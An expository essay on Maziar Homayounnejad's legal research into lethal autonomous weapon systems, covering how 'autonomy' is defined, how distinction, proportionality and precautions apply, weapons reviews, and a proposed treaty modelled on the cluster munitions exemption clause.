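# Maziar Homayounnejad on lethal autonomous weapons and targeting law

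## Who Homayounnejad is, and what "autonomy" means in a weapon

Maziar Homayounnejad is a legal researcher who writes about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. Homayounnejad began publishing this work in 2017 as a doctoral student at the Dickson Poon School of Law at King's College London. It is about whether and how such weapons can comply with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. Most of it concerns targeting law, the part that sets out whom and what a force may attack, and how.

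States have discussed these weapons, which they usually call "lethal autonomous weapon systems", since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In November 2017 the talks moved from informal meetings to a formal group of government experts, and some campaigners hoped that a ban on "killer robots" would follow. Homayounnejad argued instead that such machines could be lawful if they met a high enough standard, and that a treaty should ban only those that fall short.

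### The papers and posts

According to the biography on Homayounnejad's author page at *Opinio Juris*, a blog on international law, the research deals mainly with autonomous weapons under international humanitarian law, with arms control and non-proliferation as a second interest. The known works on autonomous weapons fall within a short period:

- 2017: *Ensuring Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems Comply with International Humanitarian Law*, a long paper on SSRN, an online archive of working papers.
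- 2017: a paper on the sense and scope of autonomy in military weapon systems.
- January 2018: *Some Thoughts on Negotiating a Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a post on *Opinio Juris*.
- By March 2018: *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Drone Swarming and the Explosive Remnants of War*, a long paper, also on SSRN.
- 19 March 2018: *Drone Swarming and the Explosive Remnants of War*, a second post on *Opinio Juris*.
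- 16 August 2018: a chapter in *Drones and Other Unmanned Weapons Systems under International Law* (2018), a book by Stuart Casey-Maslen, Homayounnejad, Hilary Stauffer and Nathalie Weizmann.
- Undated: *Precautions in (Autonomous) Attack*, a guest post on a Duke University site, which summarises research done at King's and at South Texas College of Law.

The Transnational Law Institute at King's published the compliance paper and the swarm paper. The January *Opinio Juris* post condenses pages 40 to 48 of the compliance paper, on how states should regulate the development of these weapons. The March post condenses part of the swarm paper, whose commentary on existing treaties runs from page 22 to page 65. The book chapter is narrower than the compliance paper. The book's table of contents lists it as "Ensuring fully autonomous weapons systems comply with the rule of distinction in attack",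 so it covers one rule of targeting law, while the paper covers all of it.

### The rules an attacker must follow

Distinction is one of the three main rules of targeting law, alongside proportionality and precautions in attack. All three appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions. One example shows how they differ. A covered truck is driving along a farm road near the front, and the people watching it cannot yet tell whether it is carrying soldiers or farm workers.

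Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. The watching force may attack the truck if it carries soldiers, but not if it carries farm workers. In case of doubt, the Protocol requires the attacker to presume that a person is a civilian, though states disagree about how much doubt triggers the presumption. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that distinction regulates how weapons are used, not the weapons themselves. On this view, the principle can limit when and where a commander sends an autonomous weapon, but it cannot support a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. That is mostly right, but the Protocol also prohibits attacks with any weapon that nobody can direct at a specific military objective, and a weapon with that defect is unlawful however it is used.

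Proportionality bans attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage. Suppose the watchers now see that the truck is full of soldiers, but it is passing through a crowded market. The truck is a lawful target, but the attack may still be unlawful. No formula exists for weighing the harm against the advantage. Both are forecasts, so the law judges the commander on what a reasonable person could have expected beforehand, not on how many people died. The advantage also depends on facts that no camera can see. Attacking a dozen soldiers on their way to join an assault brings more military advantage than attacking the same dozen going home on leave.

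Precautions in attack are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify targets, spare civilians, and cancel or suspend an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Breeze (2023), in evidence on AI in weapon systems, quotes the Protocol's requirement that attackers "do everything feasible to verify" their targets, and adds that the standard is not absolute. A unit with a drone overhead and an hour to spare can wait until a suspected truck leaves a market, or until it stops and the passengers climb out. A unit under fire has less time and is required to check less. In either case, the unit must stop the attack if the passengers turn out to be civilians carrying hoes.

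These duties fall on people. A 2023 workshop report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found that states seem to agree that the law lets their human agents rely on autonomous functions, to some extent, to carry them out. Someone using an ordinary weapon looks at the truck before deciding whether to attack, but the people responsible for an autonomous weapon may have to do most of their judging before launch, about a truck none of them has seen.

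### Three things people mean by "autonomy"

How much judging moves to the time before launch depends on what kind of autonomy the weapon has, but the debate about autonomy was confused from the start. Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote after the first UN discussions in May 2014 that there was a strong sense of confusion among participants about what they were discussing. In *Written Evidence (AIW0004)*, Enemark told a UK parliamentary committee that problems of terminology had often frustrated progress in Geneva, with states holding out for broad or narrow definitions. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* devotes an appendix to existing definitions. Homayounnejad's 2017 paper on the sense and scope of "autonomy" addresses this confusion, which arises because people use the word for three different things.

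Some people use "autonomy" to describe the human's role. In military usage, a person "in the loop" takes a direct part in each decision to fire, a person "on the loop" watches and can override the weapon, and a weapon is "off the loop" when nobody can guide or stop it after launch. On this scale, a weapon is more autonomous the less a person is involved, whatever technology it contains.

Others use "autonomy" to mean the complexity of the machine. They call a device "automatic" if it runs through fixed steps, and "autonomous" if it can perceive its surroundings and adapt to them. *Between Killer Robots and Flawless AI*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, attributes the debate's swings between total rejection and adoration of the weapons to confusion between these two words. The political scientist Heather Roff tried to measure complexity. According to the Future of Life Institute,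 Roff recorded whether each weapon had capabilities such as navigation, homing, target identification and firing, then combined the results into indices for self-mobility, self-direction (which relates to identifying targets) and self-determination (setting goals, planning and communicating). Most "smart" weapons scored high on the first two, but few, if any, had self-determination.

The word can also refer to the task that people hand over. A cruise missile that steers itself to coordinates that an operator entered is autonomous in navigation but does not choose its target. The University of Queensland's law school likewise says in its guide to the subject that autonomy is task-specific, and that people who hold different views of it talk past each other. The most important tasks in targeting law are selecting a target and attacking it.

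Three weapons, all much older than the current debate, show how widely the meanings of "autonomy" differ. One is an anti-vehicle mine. Another is a warship's close-in defence gun, such as the American Phalanx, which shoots down missiles in the last seconds before they hit. The third is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area and then dives onto a target and explodes. Bode and Watts (2023) caution in *Loitering munitions* that not all loitering munitions have autonomous targeting technology. One of their examples that does is the Israeli Harpy, which hunts radars.

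| Weapon | Human's role once it is active | Complexity of the machine | Task handed over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-vehicle mine | None, possibly for years | Very low: a pressure trigger | When to explode, and under which vehicle |
| Close-in gun in automatic mode | The crew watches and can stop it | Moderate: a radar and a computer that checks speed and course | Detecting, tracking and firing at incoming missiles |
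| Harpy | None after launch | Moderate: a seeker that recognises radar signals | Searching an area, picking a radar and attacking it |

The mine has the highest possible autonomy in the first column and almost none in the second. If it is buried under the farm road, it will destroy a truck whether it carries soldiers or farm workers. The Harpy wouldn't attack either truck, because trucks don't emit radar signals. Neither weapon can distinguish soldiers from farm workers, and the Harpy is safer on this road only because someone gave it a narrower kind of target.

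This matters for a common argument in favour of these weapons. TRENDS Research & Advisory, a think tank, suggests that autonomous systems could be an improvement on mines because they might be able to distinguish civilians from combatants. That may be true if "autonomy" means a more capable machine, but removing the human does not make the machine better at telling them apart. A reader who confuses the two meanings will assume a weapon has abilities that neither its independence nor its task gives it.

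### The American definition

The US Defense Department defines autonomy by the task a weapon performs rather than by its complexity. Its directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, defines them as systems that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention" by an operator. The definition explicitly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override.

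The Harpy therefore counts as autonomous, as does the close-in gun in automatic mode, even if a sailor is standing by to switch it off. A loitering munition that waits for an operator to pick the target falls into the directive's separate class of "semi-autonomous" weapons. A mine needs no further intervention, and its trigger arguably selects the vehicle, but the directive excludes mines by name. This exclusion is a policy decision, since the wording of the definition doesn't clearly require it. Mines have their own treaties, which few governments wanted to reopen.

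British military doctrine of 2017 instead defined autonomy by complexity, reserving the word for systems capable of understanding "higher-level intent and direction", which none of the three weapons can do. By that definition no autonomous weapons existed in 2017, although they have existed for decades under the American one.

Much apparent disagreement about the facts comes from differing definitions of autonomy. In the January 2018 post, Homayounnejad wrote that lethal autonomous weapon systems were "yet to be used in battle". That is hard to defend by the American definition. Phalanx guns had been at sea since 1980, and during the 1991 Gulf War one of them, in automatic mode, fired at decoys launched by the battleship *Missouri* and hit the ship. The sentence makes sense only if Homayounnejad meant something more capable than the guns and radar-hunting weapons already in service, and the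 post's technical requirements for sensing, processing and computing power suggest this. Seven years later, *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* still described weapons completely beyond human control as largely "a conceptual possibility". Yet Heller (2023), whose definition uses almost the same words as the American directive, counts weapons with a fully autonomous mode in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, and on both sides in Ukraine. Both accounts can be right because a weapon can have a fully autonomous mode without being completely beyond human control.

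Even in the American wording, the verb "select" is ambiguous. One of Heller's examples is the Russian Lancet drone, which circles a predetermined area and then, in his description, engages a "preselected" target without human intervention. By the American test, the Lancet is semi-autonomous and does not belong on the list if a person chose that particular vehicle in advance, but it does belong if the person chose only a type of vehicle and the drone found one.

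Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, explains why the line is so hard to draw. Sari argues that in military doctrine, selecting a target is a process with several stages, in which people narrow a pool of candidates by operational, legal and other criteria. For example, people may decide to target the enemy's supply trucks and specify the stretch of road and the hours, leaving the weapon to select one truck. Sari concludes that even in a genuinely autonomous system, selection is never fully automated. This seems a better account than the American definition, which treats selection as all or nothing. If people make part of the selection, they can also do part of the verification, and the harder question is whether what they check beforehand will still be true of the truck when the weapon reaches it.

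## Whether an autonomous weapon can obey the rules of targeting

Homayounnejad argues that an autonomous weapon can obey the rules of targeting if people build it well enough and send it to the right places. In the January 2018 post, Homayounnejad describes the 2017 compliance paper as a study of ways to achieve compliance in development, deployment and use. Engineers determine what the sensors can distinguish during development, a commander decides where to deploy the weapon, and an operator, if there is one, can intervene during the attack. People can therefore sometimes compensate at one stage for a weakness at another. For example, a weapon that cannot tell an army truck from a farm truck would be dangerous on a busy road but may be lawful on a road that farmers have abandoned.

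In the same post Homayounnejad names three safeguards as possible terms of a treaty: "conservative use of lethal force", shut-off capabilities, and "intelligent reversion to remote piloting". The post doesn't explain how they would work, but the general idea is clear. A weapon with conservative programming would hold its fire when its sensors left doubt, in line with the Protocol's presumption that a doubtful person is a civilian. It can wait because it has no crew to protect. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, quotes the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who argues that the law cannot strictly require soldiers to die to protect civilians, but an army can risk a machine. A shut-off lets someone end an attack that should no longer go ahead. Reversion to remote piloting gives control to a person when the weapon meets something it cannot handle.

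Remote piloting and remote shut-off both require a radio link. Armies want autonomy partly because enemies jam these links. When the jamming works, the safety of civilians after launch depends on the weapon's programming alone.

### One strike under Article 57

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out the precautions an attacker must take. Suppose a brigade wants to stop trucks from carrying ammunition along a farm road to enemy positions. Its staff propose a loitering munition that will search the road, select a truck and dive onto it.

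The Article opens with a general duty that in military operations "constant care shall be taken to spare the civilian population". The duty covers movements and manoeuvres as well as attacks, so it already applies while the munition is flying over a village on its way to the road.

The people who plan or decide on the attack must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. Because the staff cannot verify a truck that nobody has seen, they can instead verify the pattern of traffic. Three nights of drone footage show only army trucks between midnight and four, with farm traffic starting at five.

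Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, points out that pilots already attack things they haven't seen. He borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot flies to a target in bad weather. The pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance system, without gathering intelligence or analysing the law. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a targeting cell that included a lawyer had reviewed the F-16's target before the pilot took off, and nobody has reviewed this particular truck.

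Planners must then choose weapons and tactics that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimise it. The staff pick a small warhead, a six-kilometre stretch without houses, and a search that ends at four. When targets offer a similar advantage, Article 57 requires planners to choose the one that endangers civilians least, so the staff reject an ammunition store next to a clinic. They must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Jensen does not analyse this duty, although it is awkward to apply when the weapon determines the time of attack and the staff cannot announce it beforehand. They could still broadcast a general warning to stay off the road at night.

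Finally, the commander must not launch the munition if the expected civilian harm is excessive. Based on the footage, the commander expects almost none, and the crew launches the munition at one o'clock.

At 1:40 the munition finds an army truck full of ammunition. A few minutes earlier the driver had stopped at a farm, and fifteen people fleeing the fighting had climbed into the back. The truck is still a military objective, but the expected civilian harm from destroying its one load of ammunition has risen from almost none to fifteen deaths.

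Under Article 57, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The wording doesn't specify who must cancel, or to whom the problem must become apparent. If the link is working, an operator sees the passengers and calls the munition off. If the enemy has jammed the link, the passengers are not apparent to any person on the attacking side, even though the munition's camera is pointed at them. Whether they live then depends on how engineers programmed the munition months before. An instruction to break off when more than three people are in or near the vehicle would save them, but software that looks only for the outline of a truck would not.

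Jensen accepts that an attacker can't recall some weapons, such as a missile or a shell, after launching them. He quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who trace this problem back to the first person who threw a rock in anger. But he also writes that every autonomous weapon system must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, based on evidence from outside or from its own sensors. He doesn't explain why these weapons should meet a stricter test than a missile, but flight time is a good reason. A shell usually lands within a minute or two. According to a source Jensen cites, the Harpy NG, a newer version of the radar-hunting Harpy, can stay in the air for up to nine hours, and the situation around a target can change a great deal in that time.

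The commander can therefore finish choosing the weapon, place and hours, comparing targets and issuing any warning before launch. Verification and the proportionality judgment are only provisional at that point, because both can go out of date. The duty to cancel the attack can arise at any time until the munition hits.

### Whether a person must do the judging

Jensen mainly argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to carry it out. He sees no legal objection to letting a machine do the analysis if it could do so at least as well as a person. He wants the standard to be the "best application possible", not the best that humans can manage. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, argued similarly in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of following the law but should not be an end in itself.

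The obvious objection is that the Article addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", who are people. Jensen responds by citing the negotiating record. In the 1970s several delegations, including the Swiss, complained that the phrase might put too much responsibility on junior officers, but most delegations kept it because they wanted one provision to cover everyone from high command to officers in close combat. Jensen infers that whoever orders an autonomous weapon into battle is among those who "plan or decide", and so remains responsible. He extends this to the people who develop, review and approve the weapon, and concludes that there is no accountability gap.

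The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that works to uphold this law, disagrees. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2025) treats "context-specific human assessments" as a legal requirement. States have not settled what type and degree of human involvement the law demands, which SIPRI (2021) identified as a central dispute in the UN talks.

Jensen has the stronger argument about the text, which nowhere requires a person to judge at the moment of impact. But his two claims are in tension, because commanders who answer for an analysis that they hand to a machine need to know how the machine will perform it. Engineers can test how a machine recognises trucks, but it is much harder to know how it will assess proportionality. Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who asks how a system could learn the targeting principles when learning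 needs precisely labelled examples and the law is vague by design. Jensen replies that it is unclear what future technology might allow. His conclusion is therefore narrower than it first looks. He concludes that a machine that could apply the rules would be lawful, but no one has built such a machine yet.

Commanders and engineers can partly avoid this difficulty. A commander can use the weapon only where the expected civilian harm is close to zero, and engineers can program it to break off whenever people who might be civilians appear. The weapon then never has to weigh civilian lives against the value of destroying ammunition. Homayounnejad's conservative use of force thus replaces a proportionality judgment, but it has a military disadvantage. An enemy who learns of the instruction might be able to protect every truck by putting a few civilians in it, although doing so would be a war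 crime.

Shany and Shereshevsky's *Programmed to Obey* (2025) makes a normative case against autonomous weapon systems that holds even if they follow the rules better than humans do. Because this objection concerns whether compliance is enough, better sensors cannot answer it, and it does not show that Homayounnejad is wrong about compliance.

### Mere rules, or a principle?

Homayounnejad's essay on precautions, published on Duke University's Lawfire blog, is titled *Precautions in (Autonomous) Attack: Mere Rules, or a Legal Principle?* Lawyers often use "rule" and "principle" interchangeably. For example, *The principle of precautions in attack*, a guide from the Swedish aid organisation Diakonia, calls precautions a "principle" in one sentence and a "rule" in the next. This is usually not a problem for a commander, who can ask what the rules are for when they don't cover a situation. For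 a machine, someone has to decide in advance whether to treat precautions as rules or as a principle.

Suppose the munition has found no truck by four o'clock and its battery is running out. It has to come down somewhere with a live warhead. The duties to verify, weigh and cancel all concern attacks, and there is no attack here. If the law requires only those duties, the engineers can meet them all and still let the munition drop onto a farmhouse. But if the duties are examples of a wider principle, the engineers and the commander should have planned for an empty battery too.

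The text favours the wider reading, because constant care applies to military operations generally. Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja discuss this duty in *Machine autonomy and the constant care obligation* (2018), on the ICRC's law blog. They cite a study group that described constant care as a positive and continuous obligation to reduce risk and prevent harm, and they apply the duty to driverless military vehicles that carry no weapons. In a passage that Jensen quotes, they write that an autonomous aircraft should not crash into civilian objects when it loses contact with its operator.

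The study group also called constant care an obligation of conduct, meaning that it requires diligence, not a guaranteed result. This makes the wider reading less daunting for engineers, since they don't have to foresee everything or build a machine that understands a principle. Their task is to consider what the weapon will do when none of its instructions fits, and to give it a default that is safe for civilians. Holding fire is a good default in an attack, but it doesn't help when the battery runs out. For that, the munition needs somewhere harmless to land and a way to disarm itself. Homayounnejad includes neither among the safeguards he names in the January post.

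### The legal weapons review

States are supposed to look for such defects before they use a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I obliges a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state conducts this review itself, usually through military lawyers working from technical tests, and no international body checks the result. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules. In the January 2018 post, Homayounnejad does not discuss Article 36 reviews but proposes that states use the weapons' own sensors to monitor civilian harm after deployment.

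Reviewers of a new rifle check whether a treaty bans it, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can aim it. They don't check whether the rifle can recognise a civilian, because that is the soldier's job. Amoroso says autonomous weapon systems pose a new conceptual challenge because reviewers have to assess whether the system can follow the rules of distinction and proportionality, as well as whether the weapon is lawful in itself.

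Whether an autonomous weapon can obey the rules of targeting depends heavily on the setting. Suppose that in tests a weapon correctly identifies 95 percent of army trucks and mistakes 2 percent of civilian trucks for army ones. The table shows what would happen if it met 1,000 trucks on each of two roads and attacked every one it identified as an army truck.

| | Supply road at night | Ordinary road by day |
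|---|---|---|
| Army trucks | 900 | 10 |
| Civilian trucks | 100 | 990 |
| Army trucks attacked | 855 | about 10 |
| Civilian trucks attacked | 2 | about 20 |
| Share of attacks that hit civilian trucks | about 0.2 percent | about two thirds |

The weapon and its error rates are the same in both columns. A reviewer who reported only that it was "98 percent accurate with civilian trucks" would have given the commander almost no help in deciding whether to use it by day. The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that the error rates stay the same on both roads, when mud, snow or a farmer's home-made camouflage net could make them worse.

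For this reason, a simple pass or fail is not much use. Sanders and Copeland (2020), in *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, write that a review can restrict a weapon's use where it cannot predictably and reliably comply. In this case, the reviewers might approve the weapon for the supply road at night and forbid it by day. To do that, they need tests that resemble real operations. *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* (2026), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), introduces a collection of scenarios that place autonomous weapon systems in realistic operations. It is meant as a reference tool for governments, but reviewers could turn some of the scenarios into tests.

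A weapon's software may change after an army's lawyers have reviewed it. An update that improves recognition of one kind of truck can make recognition of another worse. Jensen says that states must carry out follow-up reviews of weapons that might change, adapt or "learn" on the battlefield. An army can do this between missions if it repeats its tests on each new version, but no lawyer can review a munition that changes its own behaviour in flight. The ICRC (2026) warns that when machine learning lets a weapon's functioning change after activation, users cannot understand or predict what it will do, and that this may make the weapon indiscriminate by nature. The simplest remedy is to stop the software from learning once the weapon is active.

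Jensen's whole argument depends on this procedure. He concludes that the duty of precautions does not rule out autonomous weapons provided that states review them rigorously, but he admits that states do not always observe the duty to review. Sanders and Copeland report that few states have an established practice and that no standard methods exist. Many governments don't carry out these reviews, and the others mostly do so in private, so the reviews are weak support for his argument.

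### Present weapons and possible changes to the law

A 2026 paper from the German Institute for Global and Area Studies (GIGA) argues that the autonomous weapon systems in use in the wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably tell fighters from civilians in complicated urban settings, and that this contravenes Additional Protocol I. The claim about unreliability is easy to believe, because a fighter without a uniform can look exactly like a civilian, and the difference often lies in what the person is doing or is about to do.

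The second half needs an extra step, because sending a weapon that cannot recognise civilians among them breaks the law, but using the same weapon against warships in open water may be lawful. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, had already distinguished weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons that people use unlawfully. Nathan Wood builds on this distinction in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, arguing that it is more useful to ask when commanders must take greater care, and that critics should look for actual problems instead of "chasing phantom concerns". GIGA also overstates its case in writing that no binding international law governs these weapons. Targeting law binds everyone who uses them, although there is no treaty specifically about them.

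Still, the urban problem is real. Much of today's fighting takes place in and around towns, and an army that has bought thousands of munitions for empty roads will be tempted to use them on crowded ones. On Wood's argument, the commander's restraint is the main protection for civilians. GIGA's finding is a reason to doubt that restraint will be enough, though it doesn't refute Homayounnejad, who would not allow weapons that fall short of the legal standard.

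Martin (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality*, questions the assumption, largely shared by Homayounnejad, Jensen and Wood, that the existing rules are adequate if people apply them properly. Martin thinks states are unlikely to ban autonomous weapons, which may not comply with the existing rules in some circumstances, so lawyers should ask why and how the law itself needs to change. Martin uses proportionality as the test case.

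The strike on the farm road shows why that is a sensible place to look. At one o'clock the commander reasonably expected almost no civilian harm. By 1:40 the munition's camera had recorded fifteen passengers, but the link was jammed, so no person knew about them. Proportionality depends on what people could reasonably have expected, so if the munition had hit the truck, the commander might well have broken no rule. A prosecutor could argue that the staff should have foreseen passengers or chosen a weapon that could break off the attack, but that argument would concern precautions and depend on what was feasible. One possible amendment would forbid commanders to launch a weapon that cannot act on what its own sensors detect. Jensen would probably reply that Article 57 already requires this. If so, writing it down would do no harm, although reopening the text might lead some governments to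 ask for other provisions to be removed.

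## A treaty that bans only weapons below a set standard

Homayounnejad wanted a new treaty on autonomous weapon systems that would leave Additional Protocol I unchanged. His January 2018 post recommends that states ban these weapons as a class but exempt any that meet set technical standards. The post followed the first formal UN expert meeting, held in November 2017, and opens with two reasons to expect little from those talks.

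### Divided states and fast technology

One reason was that the states disagreed. Following the scholar Denise Garcia, Homayounnejad sorts them into three camps. China, Russia and the United States opposed a ban or any specific rules in the near term and wanted more discussion of basics, such as a definition. A group of mainly EU countries wanted a political agreement, meaning a public commitment without legal force. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large and varied group of states, leaned towards a ban or a moratorium. Homayounnejad found it hard to imagine a binding outcome while a few powerful states disagreed with many smaller ones.

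It is unclear where China fits in this scheme. Evans (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems at the First and Second U.N. GGE Meetings*, lists China with Algeria and Egypt among the supporters of a prohibition. Both descriptions have some basis, because in April 2018 China said that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous weapons but not their development, and it defined them very narrowly. Evans also reports that 22 countries had called for a ban by the time of the November meeting, while Finland, Israel, Sweden, Britain and the United States thought national weapons reviews were the best way to deal with the problem.

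The other reason was how fast the technology was advancing. Homayounnejad pointed out that in the three years since the talks began, neural networks had beaten people at poker and Go, and a genetic algorithm had beaten a human pilot in a simulated dogfight. A treaty written around particular technologies would probably be obsolete by the time states ratified it. By Evans's account, however, the technical experts at the November meeting thought engineers could so far build only "stupid" autonomous weapons, and that these were more dangerous than clever ones. Homayounnejad accepted that AI still had serious weaknesses but warned that the state of the art in 2018 might look basic within five years. His forecast was good, and it is a problem for anybody who wants to write technical criteria into a treaty.

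### The clause in the cluster munitions treaty

Homayounnejad's model is the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. A cluster munition is a bomb, shell or rocket that opens in the air and scatters smaller explosives, called submunitions, over a wide area. Some do not explode during the attack and later kill people who find them. Docherty (2009), in *Breaking New Ground*, calls the treaty a comprehensive ban on a weapon that causes civilian casualties during and after attacks.

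Article 1 forbids states to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer cluster munitions under any circumstances. Article 2(2)(c) then removes some weapons from the definition. A munition escapes the ban if it has all five of these characteristics:

1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions.
2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms.
3. Each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object.
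4. Each submunition has an electronic self-destruction mechanism.
5. Each submunition has an electronic self-deactivating feature, so that it goes dead if it fails to destroy itself.

A munition must meet all five criteria to be exempt. According to EU Non-Proliferation eLearning's *Cluster munitions*, the drafters wanted to exempt a few "sensor-fused" munitions, which carry a small number of submunitions with infrared sensors for finding vehicles. The German SMArt 155 artillery shell carries two and is exempt. The American CBU-97 bomb uses similar technology but carries ten canisters, each of which releases four warheads, so it has too many submunitions whether one counts the canisters or the warheads.

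Homayounnejad is most interested in the words that introduce the list, which state that a munition has these characteristics in order to "avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". Governments can judge the five criteria against this stated purpose. If exempt munitions leave fields full of live explosives, the criteria have failed. Homayounnejad calls this a "potential mechanism", and the caution is justified, because the clause doesn't specify what happens to a munition that meets all five criteria and causes the harm anyway.

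### The same clause for autonomous weapons

A treaty on autonomous weapon systems would copy this structure. It would ban the class, then list the harms that poorly designed systems cause, for which Homayounnejad suggests "risk of indiscriminate attack", "distinction failure" and "insufficient civilian risk mitigation". It would then set minimum requirements for sensors, processing and computing power, along with the safeguards on force, shut-off and remote piloting. At regular meetings, the parties would compare the record of exempt weapons with the list of harms and amend the requirements if civilians were still suffering them. Between meetings, each state would have to monitor the effects of its own weapons and stop deploying any that were clearly causing humanitarian harm.

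Lawyers would set the standard, and engineers would try to build weapons that meet it. As long as the engineers failed, the treaty would act as a ban. Homayounnejad hoped this would reassure supporters of a ban and give reluctant states a chance to show which technologies could meet humanitarian standards and still be useful to an army.

The proposal would also shift the burden of proof. At present a state may field a new weapon unless its own reviewers find that the law forbids it. Under this treaty, it could not field an autonomous weapon until the weapon had met the criteria. The American definition of autonomous weapons includes the Phalanx gun and the Harpy, and navies that rely on Phalanx would be very unlikely to accept a treaty that banned it until it passed tests. Homayounnejad does not discuss this problem, presumably because his post describes autonomous weapons as not yet in use.

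Without the technical criteria, the proposal would add almost nothing to existing law. The UN expert group concluded that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with international humanitarian law. An article on Just Security, a law and security blog, called this "a true but rather obvious statement". Article 36 (2019), a British organisation named after the Protocol's article on weapons reviews, similarly complained that one of the group's guiding principles "adds nothing" by affirming that the law applies. Homayounnejad's criteria would provide a way to test whether a weapon can comply. Homayounnejad's post describes the kinds of criteria the treaty needs but does not draft any.

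### What a usable criterion would look like

Anyone who captures a cluster shell can open it, count the submunitions and weigh them. The treaty's negotiators had good reason to prefer features such as number and weight to a limit on how often submunitions fail. Armies had believed that about one in a hundred M85s, an Israeli submunition with a self-destruct fuse, would fail to explode, but investigators found a rate closer to one in ten after the 2006 war in Lebanon. The negotiators could also draft their list around munitions that already existed.

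A failure to recognise civilians is harder to limit. Suppose the treaty allowed at most one strike in a hundred to hit a civilian truck, and take again the weapon that correctly identifies 95 percent of army trucks and mistakes 2 percent of civilian ones for army trucks. If *p* is the army's share of the traffic and the weapon attacks every truck it identifies as the army's, then

share of strikes that hit civilian trucks = 0.02(1 − *p*) / [0.02(1 − *p*) + 0.95*p*].

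This stays at or below one in a hundred only when *p* is at least about 0.68. The weapon would therefore comply with the treaty on a road where seven in ten trucks belong to the army, but violate it where only six in ten do. Engineers cannot build compliance into the weapon, because it depends on the traffic.

The treaty could instead limit the error rate in a standard test. The sample sizes needed are manageable. If a weapon makes no mistakes with 300 randomly chosen civilian trucks, its error rate is below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. With 3,000 trucks and no mistakes, that limit falls to about 0.1 percent. But the result holds only for trucks and conditions like those in the test, so testing clean trucks in summer proves little about muddy ones in November. It is even harder to see what the test would be for fighters without uniforms.

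The more promising criteria are features that stay the same wherever the weapon is used, as the five in the cluster treaty do. They could include a maximum flight time, a limit on the search area, a warhead that disarms itself, and software that stops learning before launch. A restriction on types of target would also qualify. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asks states to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, military radars and warships. It contrasts these with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but is carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. A tank does not change in this way, although its crew may surrender.

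States could write a treaty that bans only weapons below a set standard, but it would permit less than Homayounnejad had in mind. It would allow weapons that find and attack a few unmistakable kinds of object. It could not exempt a weapon for being good at telling fighters from civilians, because nobody would know how to certify that ability.

It is also hard to say who should certify that a weapon meets the standard. The Convention on Cluster Munitions has no inspectorate, so each state decides whether its own munitions are exempt, and others can check by taking one apart. Taking a drone apart shows much less, because its behaviour depends on software that its owner can change overnight. A government that handed over the software and test images would be showing its enemies how to fool the weapon. A neutral laboratory might test weapons in confidence, but governments have shown little interest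 in anything so intrusive. The UN expert group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), leaves legal reviews to each state and makes even the exchange of review practices voluntary. In practice, each state's existing weapons reviewers would probably do the certifying.

### Regulating the human role

Scharre suggested a way round the problem of ageing criteria, which several delegations at the November 2017 meeting also favoured. As Homayounnejad reports it, the idea is to focus on the human, the one constant in war, rather than on changing technology. The question is then which decisions would still need human judgment, and why, even if a machine could perform every task in targeting. The NGO Article 36 had been making a similar case for years under the name "meaningful human control". A rule about people does not go out of date when sensors improve, but governments can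 agree on "meaningful human control" without agreeing on what an operator must know or do.

The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued in a Twitter discussion, which Homayounnejad also cites, that a robust treaty needs both kinds of rule. Rules that ignore the technology can cover unforeseen problems, but a treaty with only those rules would miss the chance to address specific, known ones. This seems right. A duty of human control would oblige the brigade's commander to understand the munition before launching it at the farm road, but only a requirement about the machine would ensure that it breaks off when its camera records fifteen passengers and the link is jammed. Homayounnejad's own list already mixes the two kinds slightly, since reversion to remote piloting is a technical feature meant to return control to a person.

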